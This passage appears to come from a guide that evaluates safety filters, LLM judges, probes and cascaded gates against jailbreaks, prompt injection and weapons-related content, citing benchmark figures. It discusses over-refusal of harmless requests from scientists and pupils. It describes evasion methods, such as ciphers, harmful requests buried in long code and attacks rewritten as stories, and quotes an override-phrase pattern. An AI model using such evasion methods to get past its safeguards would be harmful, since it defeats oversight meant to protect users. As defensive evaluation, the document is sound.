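An attack that gets past the gate doesn't always produce a harmful answer. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* found that filters could reliably detect most jailbreaks, and that the more advanced attacks that evaded them became less effective. Automated judges can also overestimate the remaining harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of usable harm. Testers should report both how many attacks pass the gate and how many produce an answer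 that would help someone do harm.

### Repeating the test after a change

Changing the language model behind a gate can invalidate its results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity caught 98.9% of the attacks in one collection, while the same method with Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The attacks were hidden in material that an AI agent reads.

The wording of an LLM judge's question is also part of the gate. Across four wordings, the same judge caught 11% to 93% of hidden instructions and flagged 1.4% to 18.9% of harmless material. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

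Detection also depends on which examples a detector stores. The detector MTK compares prompts with 1,600 stored examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of these with examples resembling one family of jailbreaks and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

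The detector's published settings were also unusually favourable. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK about 50 times per model with different random choices of examples and test prompts. The published choice ranked first by average AUC on three models and second on the fourth. They don't speculate about why, but a buyer should ask for the range of results across several such runs.

### Anthropic's comparison of training-data filters

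Sometimes the only conclusive test of a gate is to use it for its intended purpose. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They compared five kinds of filter, aiming to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data without making the resulting model worse at ordinary science.

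| Filter | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless examples | Moderate |
| Prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, applies written rules | Very high |
| Difference in loss | Compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in weapons material predict the document | Very high |
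| Word-pair classifier | Learns which words and pairs of words are typical of harmful documents | Very low |
| Name matching | Measures how densely the document mentions listed dangerous names | Lowest |

Because the difference-in-loss filter compares two models, a strange text that surprises both equally doesn't score highly, as it would with plain perplexity.

The team had no labelled documents for testing, so it generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the harmless documents, the model answered harmless chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

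The team compared the filters by F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The prompted model scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The team didn't score name matching, which it had designed to find only some of the harm.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team scanned the data with the fine-tuned classifier. They tried the classifier alone, with the prompted model as a second step, and with name matching. They then trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each, and tested what the models had learned.

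Adding the prompted model made the filter worse. The two-step version slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. Name matching didn't consistently help, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing the listed names. The team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

Filtering with that classifier at the selected threshold lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed a third of the 8.7 points above chance. The team found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose, and the mathematics results were noisy. The 2.9-point drop is modest, and the unfiltered model wasn't far above chance. The team had also compared several thresholds on these questions, so new questions might show a smaller effect.

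*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) has since shown that removing individual tokens reduced unwanted abilities as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to useful abilities.

### Why the higher score was misleading

Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated documents differed too much from real training data. The generated documents were answers to exam questions, while a real web page may be a history lesson or a badly scanned manual that mentions a dangerous substance partway through. Chen and colleagues also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that the fine-tuned classifier learned from its examples to make distinctions that the written rules did not cover.

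The prompted model may also have had an unfair advantage, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the test documents and judged them. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warned in 2002 that artificial test images are likely to bias results for systems that model images the way the generator does. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether this happened with their documents. Documents written by another model or by people would have made a fairer test.

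F1 can also mislead even when the test documents are realistic. Like precision, it depends on the base rate, so the filter with the higher F1 in a balanced test can be the worse one in use. The table compares two invented filters.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 1.5% |
| F1 if half of the documents are harmful | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| F1 if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 0.05 | 0.11 |

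The example shows that an F1 score 0.02 higher is a poor reason to choose one filter over another, even when both detect as well in use as they did in the test. But the base rate can't explain why Anthropic's two-step filter failed to reduce weapons knowledge.

Few developers can afford to train a model for each filter they consider, but they can run the candidates on the same sample of real documents, set thresholds so that each flags the same share of harmless material, and have experts label the documents on which the filters disagree. The experts should also label a random sample of the documents that every filter let through. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their filter flagged and found the expected weapons material, but flagged documents can't show how much a filter missed.

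## Comparing a borrowed tool with a filter built for the job

Anthropic got its best training-data filter by training a small classifier on examples of the harm it wanted to remove. Unlike a raw similarity score or a perplexity threshold, a filter built this way has a written policy, labelled examples of the harm, harmless examples that closely resemble it, and a threshold tuned for the job.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds such filters to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

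1. People write two lists of rules, one for harmful content and one for harmless content. In the published example on chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful list. The harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.
2. A language model without the usual refusals writes requests that fit each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
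3. Language models translate and reword these examples, add known jailbreak techniques and invent new attacks.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless prompts and answers, which they collect from contractors.
5. They fine-tune a language model on all of this material and choose the score at which it blocks.

The harmless list would matter most to the school chemistry chatbot. Under the rule on household chemicals, the training data would label as harmless questions like the one about which cleaning products must never be mixed. Sharma and colleagues call a list of permitted content essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

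Generated examples also make a purpose-built filter much less expensive than before. When the policy changes, the developers edit the lists and generate new training data. Anthropic first tried LLM judges but chose fine-tuned models because training let it fix weaknesses that testers had found, and because the fine-tuned models needed less computing.

### Three filters trained on the same attacks

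A filter's success also depends on what kind of model learns from the examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this for a company that has just noticed a new kind of jailbreak and wants to block others like it. They took six jailbreak strategies, gave each defence a few successful attacks, and had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy. Three of their five defences are relevant here:

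- regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "ignore" followed within five words by "instructions", written by a language model
- a simple classifier trained on embeddings of the prompts
- Meta's Llama Guard 2, which the researchers fine-tuned further

All three learned from the same jailbreaks, imitations and harmless prompts. The researchers then tested them on new attacks that used the same strategies and on attacks that used altered versions of those strategies. For example, one strategy was to write requests in a cipher, and its altered version used a different code.

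Given one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. The regular expressions cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they and the embedding classifier both lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the guard did. Every defence refused more harmless prompts than before, with the smallest increase for the guard.

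The guard needed many examples to do this. Without the imitations, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with about 1.3% when it had all 1,000 per strategy. The imitations only halved the success rate against the other two filters. Fine-tuning is therefore likely to offer a smaller advantage to a developer who has only a handful of examples and no way to generate more.

The guard also had an advantage because Meta had already trained it to recognise harmful content. The researchers measured refusals on real chatbot prompts after moderation tools had removed inappropriate ones, so few of the remaining prompts are likely to have resembled attacks. The models are from 2024 or earlier. The results are still useful because they compare three kinds of filter on equal terms. They probably make embeddings look better than they would in a plain similarity gate, since the embedding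 classifier learned from harmless examples that such a gate doesn't have.

### A one-digit question against five products

Within a few months, another study suggested that special training might be unnecessary. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced a test called BELLS. They asked six general models to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign, with no explanation, and compared the answers with the outputs of five products sold or given away as safety filters.

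The study's main results table appears to have its two detection columns swapped. A separate table, which covers only plain harmful requests sorted by type of harm, gives an average of 66.5% for Lakera, a commercial filter. The main table lists that same figure as Lakera's detection rate for jailbreaks. The averages for the other four products also fit the jailbreak column. The table below therefore switches the two columns back.

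| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught almost no plain harmful requests, such as a direct question about how to build a bomb. Both are designed to detect jailbreaks, not plain requests. Mariaccia and colleagues deliberately tested them outside their intended use because a real service faces every kind of misuse. The result is a useful warning against using either one as the only safeguard, but it is weak evidence that a general model beats a filter trained for the same task.

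The two groups also overlap. NeMo, the best of the five products, is itself an LLM judge that works by sending GPT-3.5 an elaborate prompt. GPT-4, which came first overall, also helped label the test prompts, although people checked the harmful and borderline ones.

Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison than LLM Guard because Meta built it to moderate content. It caught 63% of the plain harmful requests on average, while the six general models caught 75% to 86%. So general models did have an advantage in early 2025, but a smaller one than LLM Guard's 0.2% suggests.

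These results do not show that a judge of that period could have filtered prompts for a busy service. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about five of 330 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the chatbot service with 10 million daily prompts would get about 150,000 false alarms a day, and at Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of 11.5%, it would get more than a million.

### Thirty-three systems on plain requests

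*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor to BELLS, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and also measured speed and cost. It corrected the mismatch between products and tasks by running each purpose-built filter only on its main job. With that change, general models no longer led on content moderation, which here means judging plain requests and the answers to them.

The table shows some of the results for 1,400 prompts, 1,100 of them harmful. The costs are for systems that process one prompt at a time.

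| System | Kind of gate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Purpose-built filter | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | LLM judge | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Purpose-built filter | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
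| ShieldGemma-2B | Purpose-built filter | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The detection rates of the first three systems did not differ significantly. Purpose-built filters were typically about five times faster than general models, which is the main practical reason to prefer them.

The cost depends mostly on how an operator runs the model. Qwen3Guard costs twice as much as gpt-oss-120b when handling one prompt at a time. When it processes hundreds of prompts together, its cost falls from $0.13 to $0.004 per thousand, although each result may take longer. Waibl and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that purpose-built filters cost about a tenth as much as general models, but they dropped that figure from the full paper.

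For the chatbot service, Qwen3Guard would cost about $1,300 a day if it checked prompts one at a time and about $40 if it checked them in batches. The same traffic would cost about $640 with gpt-oss-120b and $4,900 with GPT-5.2. For the school chemistry chatbot, gpt-oss-120b would be cheaper than Qwen3Guard if the chatbot received 1,000 questions a day. Using gpt-oss-120b through another company's service would cost about six cents a day, while renting a graphics processor around the clock to run Qwen3Guard would cost $36 at the $1.50 an hour used in the batch test.

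Purpose-built filters differed from each other much more than the best filter differed from the best judge. Qwen3Guard caught 95% of harmful prompts, while ShieldGemma caught 18%. Qwen3Guard's rate dropped to 82% in its looser mode, which lets through prompts it labels "controversial".

Some filters also had large gaps in coverage. Microsoft's text-moderation service caught 93% of requests for sexual content and 90% of hate speech, but only 7% of requests about hacking and malware and 13% of those that threatened someone's privacy. These figures come from a single run with 100 prompts per category, but the gaps are far too large to be chance. Using that service to stop malware requests means borrowing a tool built for another job, much as using a toxicity classifier would. A buyer should compare a filter's written policy with the one the gate is meant to enforce before looking at any overall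 score.

The false-positive rates of zero come from only 300 harmless prompts, so they support only a true rate below about 1%. The chatbot service with 20 reviewers needs a rate below 0.091%. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline content and chose clearly innocent prompts, so their results don't contradict Punjabi's audit, which used harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The team also found that its own data gave one model, Ministral 3B, an unfair advantage. An uncensored model from the same family had written some of the harmful prompts, and Ministral 3B came first by a wide margin in an early run, with 97%. After the team had a different model reword those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

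### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

General models did better on jailbreaks than five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in the material an AI system reads. The table shows averages over several test sets.

| System | Kind of gate | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.3% | 81.9% | Free tier |
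| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 90.5% | 15.9% | $1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 88.2% | 14.7% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | LLM judge | 81.5% | 7.6% | $0.11 |
| PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 72.7% | 58.5% | $0.07 |

The harmless prompts in this test were worded like jailbreaks, for example an everyday question inside an elaborate role-play. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Ordinary traffic contains few such prompts, so neither figure predicts how many false alarms a normal service would get.

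The dedicated detectors flagged prompts based on their wording, while the general models classified them by what the user wanted. Waibl and colleagues treated an innocent request phrased like a jailbreak as harmless, so flagging it counted as a false alarm. An operator who wants to ban such phrasing altogether would consider many of those flags correct.

The results were reversed for prompt injection, where PIGuard caught 92.1% of the planted instructions and the best general model caught 69.2%. PIGuard flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. But the team had asked the general models whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained planted instructions. Asking about planted instructions might have narrowed the gap. In both tests, the systems that did worse were classifying texts by a different criterion from the answer key's.

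The jailbreak test also leaves out Qwen3Guard and the other leaders in content moderation, because each purpose-built filter ran only on its main job. The study therefore shows that general models beat detectors of jailbreak wording, but not whether they beat the best filters trained to recognise harm.

An operator may not need an expensive judge to detect jailbreaks. The closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much as the dedicated detectors, but the small GPT-5-nano caught 89% of jailbreaks for about the same price as PIGuard. Newer or larger models in the same family usually raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, while its predecessor flagged 25.6%, and both caught about 77% of jailbreaks. These models all date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

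### What training adds to a judge

BELLS-O includes both the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the general gpt-oss model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make it. Comparing the two shows how much special training can improve a general model.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 61.9% | 89.0% |
| Harmful answers caught | 78.8% | 90.2% |
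| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Seconds per prompt | 1.80 | 0.51 |
| Prompts without a usable verdict, out of 1,400 | 276 | 9 |

The last row suggests that the fine-tuned model was partly better at giving an answer in the required form. Two different companies hosted the models, which could explain some of the difference in speed. OpenAI measured a smaller improvement in its own tests. The score rose from 32.1% to 43.6% on its hard test with several policies, and F1 rose from 75.9% to 79.9% on ToxicChat.

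A larger general model can make up for a lack of special training. gpt-oss-120b, which had none, caught 93.5% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O, more than the fine-tuned 20-billion-parameter model. Making the fine-tuned model larger helped much less. In OpenAI's tests, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard was slightly better than the 20-billion-parameter version at applying several policies, but no better on ToxicChat or on the company's 2022 moderation texts.

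Complicated policies remain difficult for all of these models. Safety Reasoner, a model OpenAI uses internally, had the highest score on the test with several policies, at 52.2%. It mislabeled nearly half of the items under at least one policy. OpenAI suggests that training a classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks, because classifiers trained on enough good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

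A developer can use the two approaches in turn. A model that reads a policy can be used as soon as the rules are written, which suits a new service or a new kind of harm. Reviewers can then correct its decisions, and the developer can use the corrected decisions to train a faster classifier. These should include a random sample of items that the first model let through, or the classifier will learn to miss the same things.

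OpenAI also reduces delay by sometimes running Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation. OpenAI can still step in if the model detects something unsafe, but the user may already have seen part of the answer. That may be acceptable for an insulting joke, but it is much less acceptable for instructions for making poison.

### What Constitutional Classifiers cost their users

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers came in two versions with different strengths. To test the first, the company invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Nobody had found one after more than 3,000 hours, but this version refused far too many harmless requests.

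The second version was more practical. In automated tests, Sharma and colleagues found that a model guarded by it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without it. This version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day in the chatbot service. It also raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Participants in a public contest later found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

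*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the older design with three newer ones. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers (older design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
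| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter followed by a costlier one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a first check on the model's internal activity | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest advantage is that, by Anthropic's estimate, it adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, which compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But the older design, rebuilt for the new study, refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the final system refused about a third less. Two of the other new designs refused less than the final system.

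The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weak. If it were exactly as easy to break as the older design, we would expect testers to find about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although testers learn as they go. Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, which is encouraging, but Anthropic's testers have since broken earlier designs that also held up at first.

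Even so, these refusal rates are far lower than those of most borrowed tools. The 0.05% includes refusals of dangerous requests, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly refused. At that rate, the chatbot service would have at most 5,000 false alarms a day, which 20 reviewers could handle. NVIDIA's prefix and suffix check raises about as few false alarms, but it detects only nonsense strings.

Anthropic's thresholds, unlike MTK's, also worked well when moved from test data to real use. The company set the first three designs to flag about 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot prompts, and each refused a smaller share of live traffic.

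Other developers can't simply install these filters, because Anthropic builds them around its own models. Waibl and colleagues left them out of BELLS-O for that reason. All the performance figures come from Anthropic, and the filters in the 2026 study cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company worried about fraud could copy the method, but it would have to write its own rules and measure its own errors.

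### When the refusals fall on scientists

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's prompts concern biology or chemistry, and all the prompts a weapons filter refuses are among them. If the filter refuses 0.05% of all prompts, it refuses 5% of the ones about biology or chemistry. A biologist who sends 20 such prompts a day would have a 64% chance of at least one refusal each day.

Cunningham and colleagues give some reason to expect this pattern. Their check on the model's internal activity flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although they give no figures. In the final system, this check selects which exchanges the second classifier examines and contributes to the final score, so the second classifier may not correct all of the check's mistakes.

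Almost every prompt to the school chemistry chatbot is about chemistry, so its developer can't rely on a refusal rate measured on general traffic. The developer should collect several thousand real questions from pupils and teachers, have someone who knows chemistry label them, then use some to choose the threshold and the rest to test it. The developer can then add questions the filter wrongly blocks to the next round of training as harmless examples. With a plain similarity gate, the developer can only respond to these errors by raising the threshold for everyone or removing the stored request that caused the block.

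### Conditions that favour each kind of gate

A trained filter becomes more attractive as the policy settles, examples accumulate and traffic grows. A judge is easier to justify for a small service or one whose rules keep changing. The table assumes the developer tests each gate on the service's own traffic.

| Kind of gate | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that count against it |
|---|---|---|
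| Embedding similarity | The gate has to recognise a topic or close rewordings of known texts | Harmful and harmless requests share a topic |
| Perplexity | Normal traffic is long English prose and the attacks are machine-made nonsense | Users write code or several languages, or attackers write fluently |
| Toxicity classifier | Rudeness is itself the harm, and a moderator makes the decision | Dangerous requests are polite, or users write in dialect |
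| Hash matching | People pass on known files unchanged | Most harmful items are new |
| LLM judge | Traffic is light, the rules change often, or the harm depends on what the user wants | Each check must be very fast, or heavy traffic makes it too expensive |
| Model that reads a written policy | The rules are clear but few labelled examples exist | The policy is complicated, or many policies apply at once |
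| Ready-made purpose-built filter | Its maker's policy closely matches the gate's, and traffic is heavy | It has gaps in the harms that matter, or users often ask innocent questions near a forbidden subject |
| Purpose-built filter trained by the developer | The harm is serious and stable, and the developer has or can generate thousands of examples, including harmless ones that resemble it | Nobody has time to label, test and retrain |

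## Using a borrowed tool as one stage among several

A borrowed tool that is too weak to protect a chatbot alone can still reduce the work a better filter has to do. A developer can combine two filters by blocking an item only if both flag it, or by blocking it if either does. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same two rules in medicine, where they are called "believe the negative" and "believe the positive", respectively.

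If the gates make their errors independently, the combined detection rates are

both must flag: TPR₁ × TPR₂

either may flag: 1 − (1 − TPR₁) × (1 − TPR₂)

The same formulas give the combined false-positive rates, with FPR in place of TPR.

Suppose a gate that uses little compute detects 80% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of harmless ones, while a gate that uses a lot of compute detects 95% and flags 1%. The table shows how each arrangement would perform in the chatbot service with 10 million daily prompts, 1,000 of them harmful.

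| Arrangement | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap gate alone | 80% | 10% | 800 | 999,900 |
| Costly gate alone | 95% | 1% | 950 | 99,990 |
| Both must flag | 76% | 0.1% | 760 | 9,999 |
| Either may flag | 99% | 10.9% | 990 | 1,089,891 |

Blocking a prompt only when both gates flag it removes nine in ten of the costly gate's false alarms, but misses 190 more harmful prompts a day than the costly gate alone. It also saves money, because the costly gate only has to check the 1,000,700 prompts that the cheap gate flags, a tenth of the traffic. Blocking a prompt when either gate flags it catches 40 more harmful prompts than the costly gate alone and adds almost a million false alarms.

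### When two gates share a weakness

These figures are correct only if the gates' errors are unrelated. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests' errors are related. A developer who combines two filters often won't know how their errors are related either.

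Two gates that react to topic will both flag a harmless question about which cleaning products must never be mixed. Suppose the first gate flags 10% of harmless prompts, and the second flags 5% of those instead of 1%. The combined false-positive rate is then 10% × 5% = 0.5%, and the service gets 50,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. In the worst case, the first gate flags every harmless prompt that the second does, so adding it removes none of the false alarms the second gate would produce alone.

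Shared misses weaken the other arrangement. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, corrects for them by adding a covariance term c, which is positive when two tests tend to miss the same cases:

detection if either may flag = 1 − ((1 − TPR₁) × (1 − TPR₂) + c)

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven jailbreak defences, including text filters, a safety classifier and two detectors that read a model's internal activity. The defences' failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Even at 0.30, the two gates in the example would together catch 96.4% of harmful prompts instead of 99%, not much better than the 95% that the stronger gate catches alone. Most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers allowed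 for how difficult each harmful request was, which suggests that some requests are hard for every kind of defence.

False alarms overlapped too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which may describe the same experiment, reports that 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one defence when each ran separately. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 81%. But the assembled system refused 83%, because the defences affected one another. A developer therefore has to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

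### The first stage sets the limit

When a lightweight first gate decides which prompts a more resource-intensive second gate examines, the second gate never receives the prompts that the first one passes. With the first gate in the example, even a perfect second gate would leave detection at 80%. Another 200 harmful prompts a day would reach the chatbot without appearing in the second gate's log.

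The first stage needs a high detection rate more than a low false-positive rate. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the same approach in disease testing, where a highly sensitive test comes first and a highly specific one then confirms the positive results.

Perspective's value as a first stage depends on its threshold. In the ToxicChat study, it flagged only 2.7% of toxic prompts at its recommended threshold, so even a perfect judge placed behind it would have caught no more than that. At a much lower threshold, it missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts and flagged a third of the harmless ones. If its errors were independent of those of the costly gate in the example, the two together would have a detection rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, but the costly gate would have to check a third of the traffic instead of a tenth. The sample of 48 is small, but a tool that is a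 poor final judge of toxic prompts can still be a reasonable first stage.

### A keyword list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used a cascade of filters to remove text related to biological weapons from training data. They wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Users can easily undo most safeguards that developers add after training, but a model that never learned the dangerous material should be harder to misuse.

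The pipeline worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had linked to biological threats. After further selection, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program searched every document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared 91.6% of the main training data and 90.6% of the smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training.
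3. A small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, scored the rest. The pipeline discarded a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The keyword search needed only ordinary processors. Even when the team used both stages on all the data, building and running the pipeline added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the weapons-knowledge test WMDP. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing would score 25% in both versions. They measured general knowledge as the average score on four standard tests.

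| Filtering | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Keyword list alone on all data | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list alone, then both stages for the final collection | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages on all data | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They scored 9 to 10 points above chance on multiple choice, so they retained some knowledge or some skill at eliminating wrong answers.

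Filtering left the models' general abilities almost intact. The apparent improvement in two rows comes mostly from one test, predicting a passage's last word, and the study reports two different scores for the unfiltered model on that test, 47% and 52%. The results are therefore better evidence that filtering did little harm than that it helped.

Retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology papers also did not bring their knowledge up to the unfiltered model's level. But *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the work, reports that the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt contained the relevant information. A chatbot that can search the web would therefore still need a gate on its prompts or answers.

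O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this approach works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. In their tests of another team's small models, filtering out toxic text gave little protection against retraining and made the models more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

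### What the keyword list may have missed

The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in the team's test data, and a first stage needs a high catch rate. However, the web pages in that test were all pages the list had already flagged. They couldn't include a dangerous page that used none of the terms, so the 98% is weak evidence of how many such pages the list missed on the web. The team didn't measure either stage's accuracy on the full training data. The best evidence that the list missed little is indirect, and comes from the finished models having much less knowledge of the subject.

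The samples of discarded text also show two stages making the same mistakes. Both flagged an encyclopedia entry about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid, a news story about oil prices that mentioned a new variant, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. The second stage's very low threshold probably explains much of this, because the classifier removed 5.0% of the final collection at that threshold but only 2.0% at 0.5.

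Such errors are tolerable when filtering training data, but the same cascade would work poorly on user prompts because it would block students asking about the pandemic.

### Google's probes for long prompts

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The model computes that activity anyway, so running the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers use one as a first stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google's attempt to detect prompts that ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks.

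The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts hundreds of thousands of tokens long that surrounded a harmful request with ordinary code. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

This happens because the probe's score is averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the probe gives 5 to each of the 200 tokens in the harmful request and −1 to all the others. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe the team selected for further tests instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example would be 5. Windowed perplexity filters use the same idea.

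| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless short prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token run | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 42.5% |
| Probe that adds up the highest token scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.1% | 38.5% |
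| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 20.7% |

Judging a prompt by its highest probe score can cause many false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many places where the score could be high. One such design caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training it this way took 22 times the resources.

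The selected probe still missed over 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. At its false-positive rate of 0.7% on short prompts, the probe would also raise about 70,000 false alarms a day in the chatbot service.

### Sending only the unclear cases to a judge

Google paired the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash by giving the probe two thresholds. The combined system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. Flash judges only the prompts in between. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls a similar rule "believe the extreme".

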